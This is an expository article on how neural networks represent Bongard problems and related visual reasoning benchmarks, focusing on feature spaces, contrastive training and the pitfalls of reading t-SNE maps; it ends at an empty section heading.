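# Interpreting the feature spaces that networks learn for visual concept problems

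## Visual concept problems and the features networks learn from them

A Bongard problem is a puzzle of twelve small pictures in two groups of six, and the solver has to find what sets the groups apart. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the first hundred in a 1967 book on pattern recognition, as a challenge for machine vision. They are the classic example of a visual concept problem, a task that gives a few images and asks for the concept or rule that separates or links them. Researchers now train neural networks on these problems, or use them to test networks trained on other pictures. Either way, the network turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and nothing in the training determines what the numbers mean.

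In Bongard's problem 2, the shapes on the left are large and the shapes on the right are small. In another of his hundred problems, each picture on the left contains one figure and each picture on the right contains two. Most people see both answers within seconds. The collection as a whole is difficult because the relevant feature changes from problem to problem, and the solver has only twelve pictures per problem from which to identify it. Size, for example, solves the first problem but is a distraction in the second. What counts as an object can also change. *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* (Linhares, 2000) points out that a triangle counts as one object in problem 6 but as three line segments that happen to meet in problem 91.

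### The families of problems

One hundred puzzles are too few to train a network on, so Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *BONGARD-LOGO*, generated 12,000 with programs in LOGO, a language that draws by moving a pen along lines and arcs. In 3,600 of them, the concept is an exact sequence of strokes, and a wrong picture may differ from the right ones only by having a zigzag in place of a straight line. In another 4,000, the concept is which of 627 shape categories appear. The remaining 4,400 use 25 abstract attributes, such as convex or symmetric. Bongard wanted solvers to state the rule in words, but *BONGARD-LOGO* has them assign a new picture, the query image, to one of the two groups using the twelve support images. This makes scoring automatic, with chance at 50%, but it also lets a solver score well without stating a rule.

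Two later sets use photographs. Bongard-OpenWorld has 1,010 problems made from web images, each with its own free-form concept, and Bongard-HOI has about 53,000 problems on 242 human–object interactions, such as riding a bicycle rather than just standing next to one (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026, *RuleForge*). Scores on OpenWorld need some care because its images are links to the web and many no longer work. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) tested its method on only 44 of the 200 test problems because each of the others had at least one image that failed to load.

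Everyday concepts in photographs are often easy to pick up from what the picture contains. In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) therefore returned to Bongard's own abstract concepts and used an image generator to create 5,400 problems that express them in realistic scenes. They found that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, recognised coarse concepts but kept failing on fine ones.

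Raven's Progressive Matrices are a psychological test of fluid intelligence. Each item is usually a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) lists PGM and RAVEN as early versions for neural networks. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) describe the matrices as less visually rich but logically deeper than Bongard problems, which require the solver to define a new visual property each time.

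Each task in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, has a few pairs of coloured grids that show a transformation before and after. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer is correct only if it matches the target grid exactly. ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark of the same kind, groups 480 tasks around concepts such as "inside and outside".

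Relational match-to-sample is a test from developmental and comparative psychology. The experimenter gives two sample images the same made-up name and asks which of two further images also has that name. In the version used in *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), the samples might both show objects in the order small, large, small. One candidate repeats that order with new shapes and colours, while the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the order. Neither choice is wrong, so the answer shows whether the solver generalised from the relation or from the objects. Young children tend to match by the objects and shift to the relation as they grow up.

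### Where models stand now

The best models solve nearly all the problems in two of these families. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists November 2026 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 of 98.5% on the first version of ARC, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. On relational match-to-sample, Minegishi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the relational match every time. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell, to 82.5%, only when the relation was equality of number, which is harder.

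The ARC scores are weaker evidence about vision than they look. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that nearly all ARC evaluations give the model each grid as a table of colour codes. When they gave OpenAI's o3 the ConceptARC tasks as images instead, its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. Newer models may well handle images better, but the two input formats clearly test different things.

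Bongard problems are still hard for current models. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reported results for GPT-6-Sol, a September 2026 model from OpenAI, on a large set of generated problems with known rules. Without any training on the puzzles, it chose the right rule from a list of options in 68.8% of problems with ordinary rules and 84.1% of problems whose rule combines simpler ones. When it had to state the rule itself, it succeeded in 21.3% and 5.3%, respectively. A small language model graded these answers by comparing them with the official rule, and it agreed with human graders 94% of the time. It presumably gave no credit for an unofficial rule that also separates the twelve pictures. That could widen the gap somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 84.1% against 5.3%. Training on the puzzles helps only partly. Of the four small open models that Xu and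 colleagues trained, the best at explaining ordinary rules reached 38.3%, and a different model was best at explaining new combinations, at 16.8%.

The recent figures for Bongard's original hundred problems come from older models. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) observed that no vision system had come close to solving them all. Langenfeld and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, state rules for problems 2 to 100, and human raters accepted 44. The count rose to 51 with a system that also wrote small programs to check candidate rules. In the human data from *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2025), the average person solved about 47, and the five best averaged about 63. Models have improved a lot since, so 51 is best read as a lower bound for current models.

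A correct answer does not show which property produced it. In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a strip. Beger and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 produced the correct output but gave a different rule, which was to find the colour codes that occur least often, sort them by size, and return the second smallest. The rule a model states is not always reliable either. Langenfeld and colleagues warn that a model's stated rule might be to separate spirals from non-spirals when in practice the model relies on some other cue. Researchers are therefore interested in examining the features inside the model.

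### How a picture becomes a vector

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the results on. Each resulting number is the value of a unit. In *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, Kharagorgiev (2018) trained a small network to classify drawn shapes. Its first layer slides 16 filters, each three pixels square, across a picture of 104 by 104 pixels, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps in the same way, and those filters come to respond to parts of shapes and to whole shapes. Kharagorgiev took 1,050 of these maps and reduced each to one digit, 1 if the filter responds strongly anywhere in the picture and 0 otherwise. Each picture becomes a vector of 1,050 zeros and ones, which changes little when a shape moves across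 the picture.

Larger networks give a summary vector directly. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) studies encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. These encoders cut a picture into patches and pass them through 24 layers. Each layer gives a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the whole picture. This vector is the picture's embedding at that layer, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. One picture therefore has 24 embeddings, and a concept that is undetectable at layer 3 may be easy to detect at layer 20.

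An embedding can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space usually involves many units. Suppose that enlarging a shape always raises unit 1 by 3 and unit 2 by 4. Other changes to the picture also affect these units, so neither unit measures size on its own, but the direction (3, 4) corresponds to enlargement. One way to look for such a direction is to subtract the embedding of a small triangle from that of a large triangle. If doing the same with circles gives nearly the same vector, there is some reason to call its direction "size".

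### Pulling together and pushing apart

The arrangement of the points depends on the training task. *DiRGeo* (2026) compares three encoders that cover the common training tasks. One learned to name the object in a picture, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and CLIP learned by contrasting images with texts. Contrastive training bears most directly on visual concept problems because it acts on the distances between points.

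In its simplest form it works on pairs. The trainer shows the network two images and marks them as belonging together or not. Bongard problems supply such pairs readily: twelve pictures make 144 ordered pairs, and Youssef, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Solution to Bongard Problems*, rewarded a solver for judging whether the two pictures in a pair came from the same group. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For two embeddings at distance *d*, a standard choice is

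$$L = d^2 \ \text{ for the same group}, \qquad L = \max(0,\ m-d)^2 \ \text{ for different groups,}$$

where *m* is a margin that the trainer sets beforehand. Take *m* = 2. Two pictures from the same group at distance 1.5 incur a loss of 2.25, and the next training step adjusts the network's weights so that they move closer. Two pictures from different groups at distance 0.5 also incur (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25, and the step drives them apart. Beyond a distance of 2 the loss is zero and the pushing stops. CLIP's training follows the same idea with captions: it pulls a picture towards its own caption and away from the captions of other pictures.

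The loss depends only on distances. Rotating the space changes nearly every coordinate but leaves the distances, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect a particular unit to represent a concept such as size. It also contains no concept names, so the network can use any property of the pictures that produces the right distances.

### Sorting by the nearest centroid

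Given a feature space, a query image is easy to classify. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the embeddings of each group of support images and assigns the query to the group whose average, the centroid, is closer. Suppose the space has two dimensions and, for simplicity, each group has three support images. The large shapes have embeddings (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with centroid (5, 2). The small shapes have embeddings (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3), with centroid (1, 3). A query with embedding (3.5, 4) is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 from the first centroid and √(2.5² + 1²) ≈ 2.69 from the second, so the classifier labels it large.

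The decision depends only on the query's position along the difference vector between the centroids, (5, 2) − (1, 3) = (4, −1). Comparing the distances reduces to a single test, which labels the query large if 4*x* − *y* exceeds 9.5. Here 4*x* − *y* is 10, so the decision is narrow. Moving the query any distance at right angles to the difference vector does not change the answer.

Haim and McNamee ran this procedure on real Bongard-type problems, with encoders that had never trained on them. The better encoder, DINOv3, correctly sorted 64.2% of queries in Bongard-LOGO and 58.2% in Bongard-OpenWorld. Raw pixels and a network with random weights stayed close to chance, which is 50%. General training on pictures therefore puts some information about these concepts into the distances between embeddings, though 58.2% is only about eight points above chance. Part of the shortfall may come from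 the classifier, since a concept that shifts the embeddings only slightly can be obscured by everything else that varies between pictures. The difficulty that Linhares raised may also contribute. An encoder gives a picture the same vector whatever the other eleven pictures are, so a triangle can count as one object in one problem and three lines in another only if the vector already encodes both readings.

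### A space that separates, with features nobody has named

In a passage that Kharagorgiev quotes, Bongard wrote that the purpose of learning lies less in the classifying rule than in "finding a feature space in which such separation is possible". He thought the rule was easy to find once a good space existed, but that the raw input could not serve as that space. In an image that Linhares recounts, the two classes interpenetrate in the space of raw inputs like water and a sponge, so no flat surface can divide them. For example, shifting a large outline by a few pixels changes many of the pixel values but not the outline's size.

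But finding such a space doesn't mean understanding it, as Kharagorgiev's solver shows. For each problem, the solver searched its 1,050 features for one that split ten of the twelve pictures correctly, and held back the other two. In problem 6, triangles against quadrilaterals, six features split the ten perfectly. Only feature 731 also gave the two remaining pictures different values, and it sorted them correctly. Feature 731 could be responding to three corners, sharp angles, or some texture of slanted edges that triangles in this style of drawing happen to have, and the sorting would be the same in each case. In problem 62, two features passed the same checks, but both put the remaining pictures in the wrong groups. Some of these perfect splits may be luck, since if the 1,050 features were independent coin flips, about two of them would split any ten pictures perfectly.

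Large filled shapes use more ink than small ones, and two figures use more ink than one figure of the same size. A network could therefore solve both problems from the beginning by measuring only ink, unless whoever drew the pictures carefully varied the sizes and fillings. Its space would then contain neither size nor number. A simpler property that varies with the concept, as ink does here, is a confound. The features in a learned space come without definitions, unlike those in solvers that start from a hand-written visual vocabulary, such as the one in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2018).

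### Present, organising, used

People mean at least three things when they say that a space "has" the concept of number. The concept may be present, so that one can read it from the vectors. It may be organising, so that distances in the space follow it and pictures with the same number lie close together. Or it may be used, so that the model's answers depend on it.

A network's feature space can contain a property that the network does not use and that does not organise the space. For example, a toy network could embed each picture as (ink, number of figures) and answer "left" whenever the first coordinate is above 5. Suppose four pictures lie at (8, 1), (8, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Number is present, since the second coordinate gives it without error. The network does not use it, because changing the 2 in (8, 2) to a 1 leaves the answer as "left". Number does not organise the space either,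 because (8, 1) is at distance 1 from (8, 2), which has a different number of figures, and at distance 6 from (2, 1), which has the same number.

Multiplying the second coordinate by 20 puts pictures with different numbers of figures at least 20 apart, while the pictures with one figure are 6 apart. A plot of the space would show two clusters, one for each number, but the network still answers by ink. If the network instead uses the original scale and answers by whether the second coordinate exceeds 1.5, number decides every answer, while the clusters follow ink. Clear clusters for a concept are thus poor evidence that the network uses it, and a concept that hardly affects the distances may determine the answers.

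Minegishi and colleagues found a version of this in real vision-language models. They compared the images' vectors layer by layer and found that early layers group the images by shared objects and late layers by shared relation. To test whether the models used these groupings, they intervened on the attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another. When the models answered immediately, the choice depended on particular heads, some of which pushed the answer toward the shared relation and others toward the shared objects. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they reached the relational answer without relying on the relational heads.

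## Reading a two-dimensional map of the space

Nobody can look at a space with a thousand axes, so researchers often start by using an algorithm to place every vector on a plane. They then look for clusters and try to work out what the points in each one share. Youssef and colleagues did this for Bongard's original problems and suggested three concepts that their network might have learned: number, change of size and position. None of the three fits the problems' actual rules very well, though all are plausible at first sight. t-SNE, the method they used to make the map, adds further difficulties.

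### An agent that compares pairs

Youssef and colleagues trained their solver, which they call the agent, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. The agent only judges whether two pictures come from the same group and doesn't have to state a rule. They chose this format because people seem to solve Bongard problems by going back and forth between pairs of pictures, and because Bongard often drew pairs of nearly identical pictures, one in each group, to lead people to the answer.

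Of the 144 ordered pairs in each problem, 72 have both pictures in the same group, so guessing is right half the time. Twelve of those 72 pair a picture with itself, so an agent that only recognises identical pictures, and answers "different" to everything else, gets 84 of the 144 right, or 58%.

The agent learned good features for about 27 of the hundred problems, by the authors' count. They ranked the problems by the agent's reward over 100 pairs and mapped the features for the best nine. Each point on the map represents a pair of pictures, and its colour indicates the problem. They calculated each point's vector by subtracting one picture's embedding from the other's and dropping any minus signs, so embeddings of (5, 3) and (2, 7) give (3, 4).

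Mapping differences between embeddings is reasonable. If the network has a common direction for size, the difference vector between a large and a small triangle is nearly the same as the one between a large and a small wave, however far apart the embeddings of triangles and waves are. Points from two problems that look nothing alike would then mix on the map, which is what Youssef and colleagues looked for.

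### Three readings of the map

The evidence for a concept of number comes from problems 23 and 70. In problem 23, the pictures on the left contain one figure and those on the right contain two. Problem 70 shows twig-like branching lines, which Youssef and colleagues describe as having one main branch on the left and two or more on the right. Both problems' points are scattered over the map, but points of one tend to be close to points of the other. The researchers suggest that the agent has learned some concept of numerosity.

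They base "change of size" on problems 43 and 22. Problem 43 has waves whose amplitude grows from left to right in one group and shrinks in the other. In problem 22, each picture contains several shapes, which have about equal areas in the left-hand pictures and very different areas in the right-hand ones. They grant that the two rules do not seem similar. But they noticed that most of the left-hand waves in problem 43 change only a little in amplitude, while the right-hand ones seem to change a lot. This would parallel the small and large differences in area in problem 22.

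Their example for position is a part of the map where problems 51, 78 and 8 overlap. In the left-hand pictures, problem 51 has two circles close together, problem 78 has line segments that would meet at a single point if extended, and problem 8 has shapes on the right side of the frame. They again saw no obvious similarity, and settled on position only "after close inspection". In support, they add that position doesn't matter in any of the other problems in the best nine.

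The agent makes only binary decisions and has no outside grounding for what it learns, so a person has to interpret the result. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that this lets human bias into the analysis, and they consider the bias unavoidable because there is no predefined set of properties to choose from. They present the readings as hypotheses.

### Comparing the readings with the rules

The *Index of Bongard Problems*, a web page that lists the concepts in the solutions of several hundred problems, provides a predefined set of properties, although it wasn't made for this purpose. Its entry for number contains 17 of Bongard's hundred problems, including 23 but not 70, which is listed under recursion, tracing along a line, and the trunk of a tree-like structure. The problems within each of the three readings have no entry in common. Some problems from different readings do share an entry.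 Problems 43 and 70 both involve tracing along a line, and 22 and 78 both depend on whether something is true of all the objects in a picture.

The index leaves out specific small numbers because they are so common, so the lack of any mention of problem 70 is not conclusive. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems uses the tag "two" in both its *BP70* and *BP23* entries, which gives the number reading a little support.

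However, the official rule for problem 70 differs from the one Youssef and colleagues describe. Under the official rule, the right-hand pictures have second-order side branches, meaning branches that grow from other branches, and the left-hand pictures don't. A stem with five twigs therefore belongs on the left, while a stem with a single twig that itself has a twig belongs on the right, even though it has fewer branches. "Number" fits this rule only if one counts levels of branching, and then it is no longer obvious that this is the same feature that separates one figure from two.

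The size reading conflicts with a remark by Youssef and colleagues in the same paper that Bongard often took a wave from one group of problem 43 and inverted it for the other, to make the rule easier to find. A wave and its mirror image change in amplitude by the same amount. To the extent that Bongard drew the problem this way, the two groups can differ in the direction of the change but not in its size.

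The direction of the wave, in turn, is a problem for the position reading. Whether a wave grows towards the right or left is surely a matter of position, so problems 51, 78 and 8 are not the only ones in the best nine where position matters. Those three are also not very similar to each other. Sliding the whole drawing from one side of the frame to the other reverses the answer in problem 8 but changes nothing in problems 51 and 78, which depend on how the parts of the drawing lie relative to one another.

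### Other reasons for the points to mix

The amount of ink could explain the mixing of problems 23 and 70. Two outlines usually take more ink than one, and a twig with second-order branches usually takes more than a twig without them, so a network that measured only ink would find much the same difference in both problems. Similarly, a network that measured which side of the frame has more ink might find much the same difference in problems 8 and 43. That side contains the shape in problem 8 and probably the larger amplitude in problem 43, since a taller wave needs a longer line. Yet the authors assigned these two problems to different concepts.

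The training itself may also cause mixing between problems. Youssef and colleagues used contrastive learning, which pulls pictures from the same group together. Where it works, two pictures from the same group have nearly the same embedding, so their difference vector is close to zero whatever the rule is. These same-group pairs are half of all pairs, and the training presumably worked best on the nine problems with the highest rewards. The problems would therefore probably mix a good deal even if no two of them shared a concept. Only pairs of pictures from different groups can show what separates the groups.

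Pairs that match a picture with itself are the extreme case, because their difference is exactly zero in every problem. If the map included all 144 pairs for each of the nine problems, 108 points in nine colours would share this zero vector. Youssef and colleagues do not state whether they plotted these pairs.

Dropping the minus signs can also bring unrelated pairs together. The embeddings (5, 3) and (2, 7) differ by (3, −4), so one unit goes up and the other goes down. A pair that differs by (3, 4), with both units going up, maps to the same point, although the two directions are 106 degrees apart.

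Memorisation is also hard to rule out. The paper describes no held-out pictures or problems, and it leaves generalisation to new problems to future work. Kharagorgiev's solver at least had to sort two pictures that were not used to choose its feature. An agent that repeatedly sees the same pairs can do well by remembering which group each picture belongs to, and its difference vectors may then reflect how the network stored those answers. The agent's failure on about 73 problems is some evidence against this explanation, because a network that memorised freely should have solved those too. But some sets of pictures are easier to tell apart than others, and therefore easier to memorise.

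### How easily a shared label turns up

The readings came after the map, and it's not difficult to find something that two Bongard problems have in common. Suppose an analyst considers 20 attributes, such as number, size, position and symmetry, and each independently fits a given problem with probability 0.2. That probability is an assumption, but 17 of Bongard's hundred problems are about number, so it is probably not far off for a broad attribute. Any one attribute fits both of two random problems with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that none of the 20 fits both is 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44, so two random problems share at least one attribute about 56% of the time.

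Nine problems form 36 pairs, and about 20 of those pairs would share an attribute. Nine problems also form 84 sets of three, and three random problems share an attribute about 15% of the time, so an analyst could expect about a dozen such sets as well. If the analyst may also reword attributes, for example from "branches of the second order" to "two or more branches", there might in effect be 40 attributes, and the chance that two random problems share one rises to 80%.

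The readings may still be right, but finding a label is only limited evidence for them. Even if the analyst always found a label when there was a truly shared concept, finding one would be only about 1.8 times (1/0.56) as likely with a shared concept as without.

It would help if someone who had not seen the map wrote down each problem's attributes and predicted which problems should mix. If the number reading is right, pairs that cross the groups in problem 31 (one line against two) should land near those of problem 23, and perhaps near those of problems 85 to 91, whose rules also count parts or elements. Matching the amount of ink across pictures and running permutation tests, which shuffle the labels to see what chance produces, would make this check stricter.

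### Skipped pairs

Youssef and colleagues also offer evidence from the agent's behaviour. In an extended version of the task, the agent may skip a pair, which replaces one of the two pictures with another. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1 and a skip scores 0.

In one sequence from problem 23, the agent gets a small circle and a cross and skips, then skips again when a rectangle replaces the cross. The next picture contains a small circle and a big one, and the agent correctly answers that it belongs to the other group. In problem 43, the agent skips a pair of waves, one spiky and one rounded, and answers correctly when a similar spiky wave from the opposite group replaces the rounded one. The authors see this as a form of counterfactual, a test of what would happen with a different picture. They think it often lets one follow the agent's deduction, which resembles how a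 person would pick out informative pairs.

But the agent may be unable to choose which picture comes next. The paper describes the wave in problem 43 as if the agent had picked it, but it adds only a single skip action and describes no way for the agent to choose among the other pictures. If the environment draws the next picture at random, the apt comparison at the end of each sequence is partly due to luck and partly due to the selection of examples. All three printed sequences end in a correct answer.

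Guessing at random between the two answers earns 0 on average, the same as skipping, so any benefit from skipping must come from the next pair. A skip therefore indicates at most that the agent's training favours waiting for a better picture to pair with the one it keeps, which is closer to a measure of confidence than to a chain of reasoning.

If skips are treated as a sign of low confidence, those in problem 23 are evidence against the number reading. A small circle and a cross are one figure each, so an agent that counts figures should find them one of the easiest pairs to match. This agent skipped that pair and the rectangle too, and answered only when the other picture contained an additional big circle, which also added a lot more ink.

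### How t-SNE places the points

Even a map without these problems would need careful reading because of how t-SNE works. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), a republished version of their article, presents it as a variation on the earlier Stochastic Neighbor Embedding. Both methods are designed to keep each point's neighbours close to it on the map.

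t-SNE starts by turning distances into weights. For each point *i*, it divides a total weight of 1 among all the other points and gives most of it to the nearest:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here *x* is a point's vector in the full space, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. If a point has only two neighbors, at distances 1 and 2, and 2σ² = 1, the exponentials are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, so the nearer neighbor gets 95% of the weight and the farther one 5%.

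The user does not set σ directly. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts σ for each point until the entropy of its weights equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. The split of 95% to 5% corresponds to a perplexity of 1.2, or little more than one neighbour. Typical values are between 5 and 50. Points in dense regions end up with a small σ and points in sparse regions with a large one. The algorithm then combines the two weights for each pair, where *n* is the number of points:

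$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Next, the algorithm puts the points on a plane, at positions *y*, and computes weights there with a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This is the t-distribution to which the method owes the "t" in its name. It falls off much more slowly than the exponential, so points that are only moderately far apart in the full space may have to move much farther apart on the plane before their weight is equally small. Finally, the algorithm shifts the points little by little to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of weights:

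$$L = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Neighbours that end up far apart on the plane have a large *p* and a small *q*, so they add a lot to this sum. For two points that are far apart in the full space, *p* is close to zero, and their exact distance on the plane makes little difference. So the method mainly keeps neighbours together and does little to preserve large distances. It also stops at the first arrangement that no small shift improves, so the result can depend on where the points started.

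Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the method on data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adapts σ to the local density. They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances well, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced, and with 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried showed the distances well. At a perplexity of 2, 500 random points in 100 dimensions seemed to form dramatic clusters. Youssef and colleagues report neither the perplexity nor the random seed of their map, so readers cannot tell how much of its arrangement would stay the same in a second run with other settings.

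### The same map from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a map cannot tell its reader how strong the clusters are. They measure strength mainly with the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

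$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the whole dataset is the average over its points. It is close to 1 when the clusters are far apart for their size, close to 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when clusters overlap.

Suppose there are two clusters, with points in the same cluster at distance 1 and points in different clusters at distance 2. The silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 96 to every squared distance, which is always possible in a space with enough dimensions, changes the squared distances from 1 and 4 to 97 and 100, so the distances become about 9.85 and 10. All the points are now almost equally far apart, and the score drops to about 0.15/10 = 0.015.

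The t-SNE map stays the same. With 2σ² = 1, as before, the exponentials are now e⁻⁹⁷ and e⁻¹⁰⁰. One is still e³ ≈ 20 times the other, so two points at these distances again get 95% and 5% of the weight. In general, adding a constant *C* to the squared distances multiplies every exponential in the formula for *p* by the same factor, exp(−*C*/2σ²), which cancels out of the fraction for every σ. The search for the right perplexity therefore ends at the same values of σ, and after that the algorithm uses only the weights.

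Bergam and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. For any clustered dataset, there is another with exactly the same possible maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. A perfectly clustered map, with a score of 1, can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They also built such a counterpart for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. Many researchers first compress their data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The match is then no longer exact, but their experiments suggest that the maps can still look similar when one dataset is much more strongly clustered than the other.

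The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours as before and the groups are in some sense still there. A more worrying result in the same paper is that when all points are nearly the same distance apart, tiny changes to the distances can turn any possible map into any other. In one example, changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% produced strikingly different maps. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so this may well apply to the feature spaces of networks.

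Adding a single point can also distort the map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly separated the clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. In a map of difference vectors, the zero vectors from self-pairs might have a similar effect, since the difference vector for every pair of nearly identical pictures lies close to them. Whether this happened in the 2022 study depends on details that Youssef and colleagues don't give.

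*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2025) maps the features that an image classifier learned from photographs of ten kinds of things, including deer and trucks. Images that were ambiguous to the classifier appeared in clean, separate clusters on the map. The paper also adds pictures of textures, which the classifier had never trained on. Some of these landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars, even though their vectors in the full space had a mixed character.

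Liu and colleagues traced the effect to sudden jumps in where the map places points. In simulated data with two overlapping groups, they moved a new point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way across. Points in the overlap therefore land in one cluster or the other, leaving a gap on the map that isn't in the data.

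### What t-SNE gets right

*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) summarises several proofs that t-SNE keeps clusters well separated on the map if they are well separated in the full space. The map should therefore show any strong clusters in a feature space. But the condition is demanding, and Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work on real datasets that have clear clusters but don't meet it. t-SNE fails to show those clusters even with reasonable tuning.

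The invariance behind the exaggeration is also useful, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE is unaffected by such an addition, unlike methods that try to reproduce the distances themselves. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 encyclopedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. t-SNE produced clusters that matched topics such as mathematics and video games. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, produced a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure. Across the four datasets in their comparison, t-SNE was the best of six methods at keeping neighbours together, while PCA and multidimensional scaling were best at preserving overall distances.

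Whether the example with distances of 9.85 and 10 is a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. The map correctly shows that there are two groups, which a plot of the raw distances would probably have hidden, but it is useless for judging how strongly the network separates them.

The readings by Youssef and colleagues are mostly about which problems' points are neighbours, which t-SNE tries to preserve, so to that extent the tool is suitable. But the readings also depend on how separate or mixed the coloured classes are, and Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, advise against using t-SNE to judge that. They consider it suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. Bergam and colleagues disagree about outliers, and they seem to have the better case. They proved that no t-SNE map can show a point as extremely far from all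 the others, whatever the data. In a sample of 5,050 users' financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. This map is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a network represents one picture in a problem as utterly unlike the other eleven.

### Using a map and reporting it

A map is most useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. De Bodt and colleagues compare it to a microscope and give examples from their own work, such as an unexpected cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. A map is also a quick way to find duplicates, wrong labels and processing errors. But they warn that people tend to see clusters where there are none, and advise against basing any definitive claim about the data on a two-dimensional map.

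Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often treat the gaps between clusters on two-dimensional maps as real distances, despite the long-standing warning against doing so.

A simple precaution is to colour the same map in several ways. Youssef and colleagues coloured their points by problem. Colouring them by the difference in ink between the two pictures would show whether ink varies smoothly across the regions they interpreted as number. Colouring them by whether the two pictures come from different groups would show how much of the mixing comes from same-group pairs with differences close to zero. Either colouring might have ruled out an interpretation before publication, though neither would settle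 what the network had learned.

Anyone who publishes a map should report the perplexity, the starting positions, the software version and the range of settings tried, and should include at least one map made with a different method. If that method is PCA, the axis labels should give the share of the variation that each axis captures. This share can be small. In the encyclopedia data, the first two axes together captured less than 7%. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the map preserves neighbours. The measure counts how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are still among its ten nearest on the map.

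The report on a map of Bongard pairs should also specify which pairs are on it, whether the network had trained on them, and whether the authors chose their labels before or after seeing the map. De Bodt and colleagues advise against computing anything from the two-dimensional coordinates, since the distortions would carry over into the results. To check whether problems 23 and 70 really mix, one would use the original difference vectors, leave out the same-group pairs, and count how often the nearest neighbours of one problem's pairs come from the other.

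## Measuring how the full space is arranged

Working with the original vectors avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional map, but the results still depend on which vectors the analyst measures.

### Choosing the vectors

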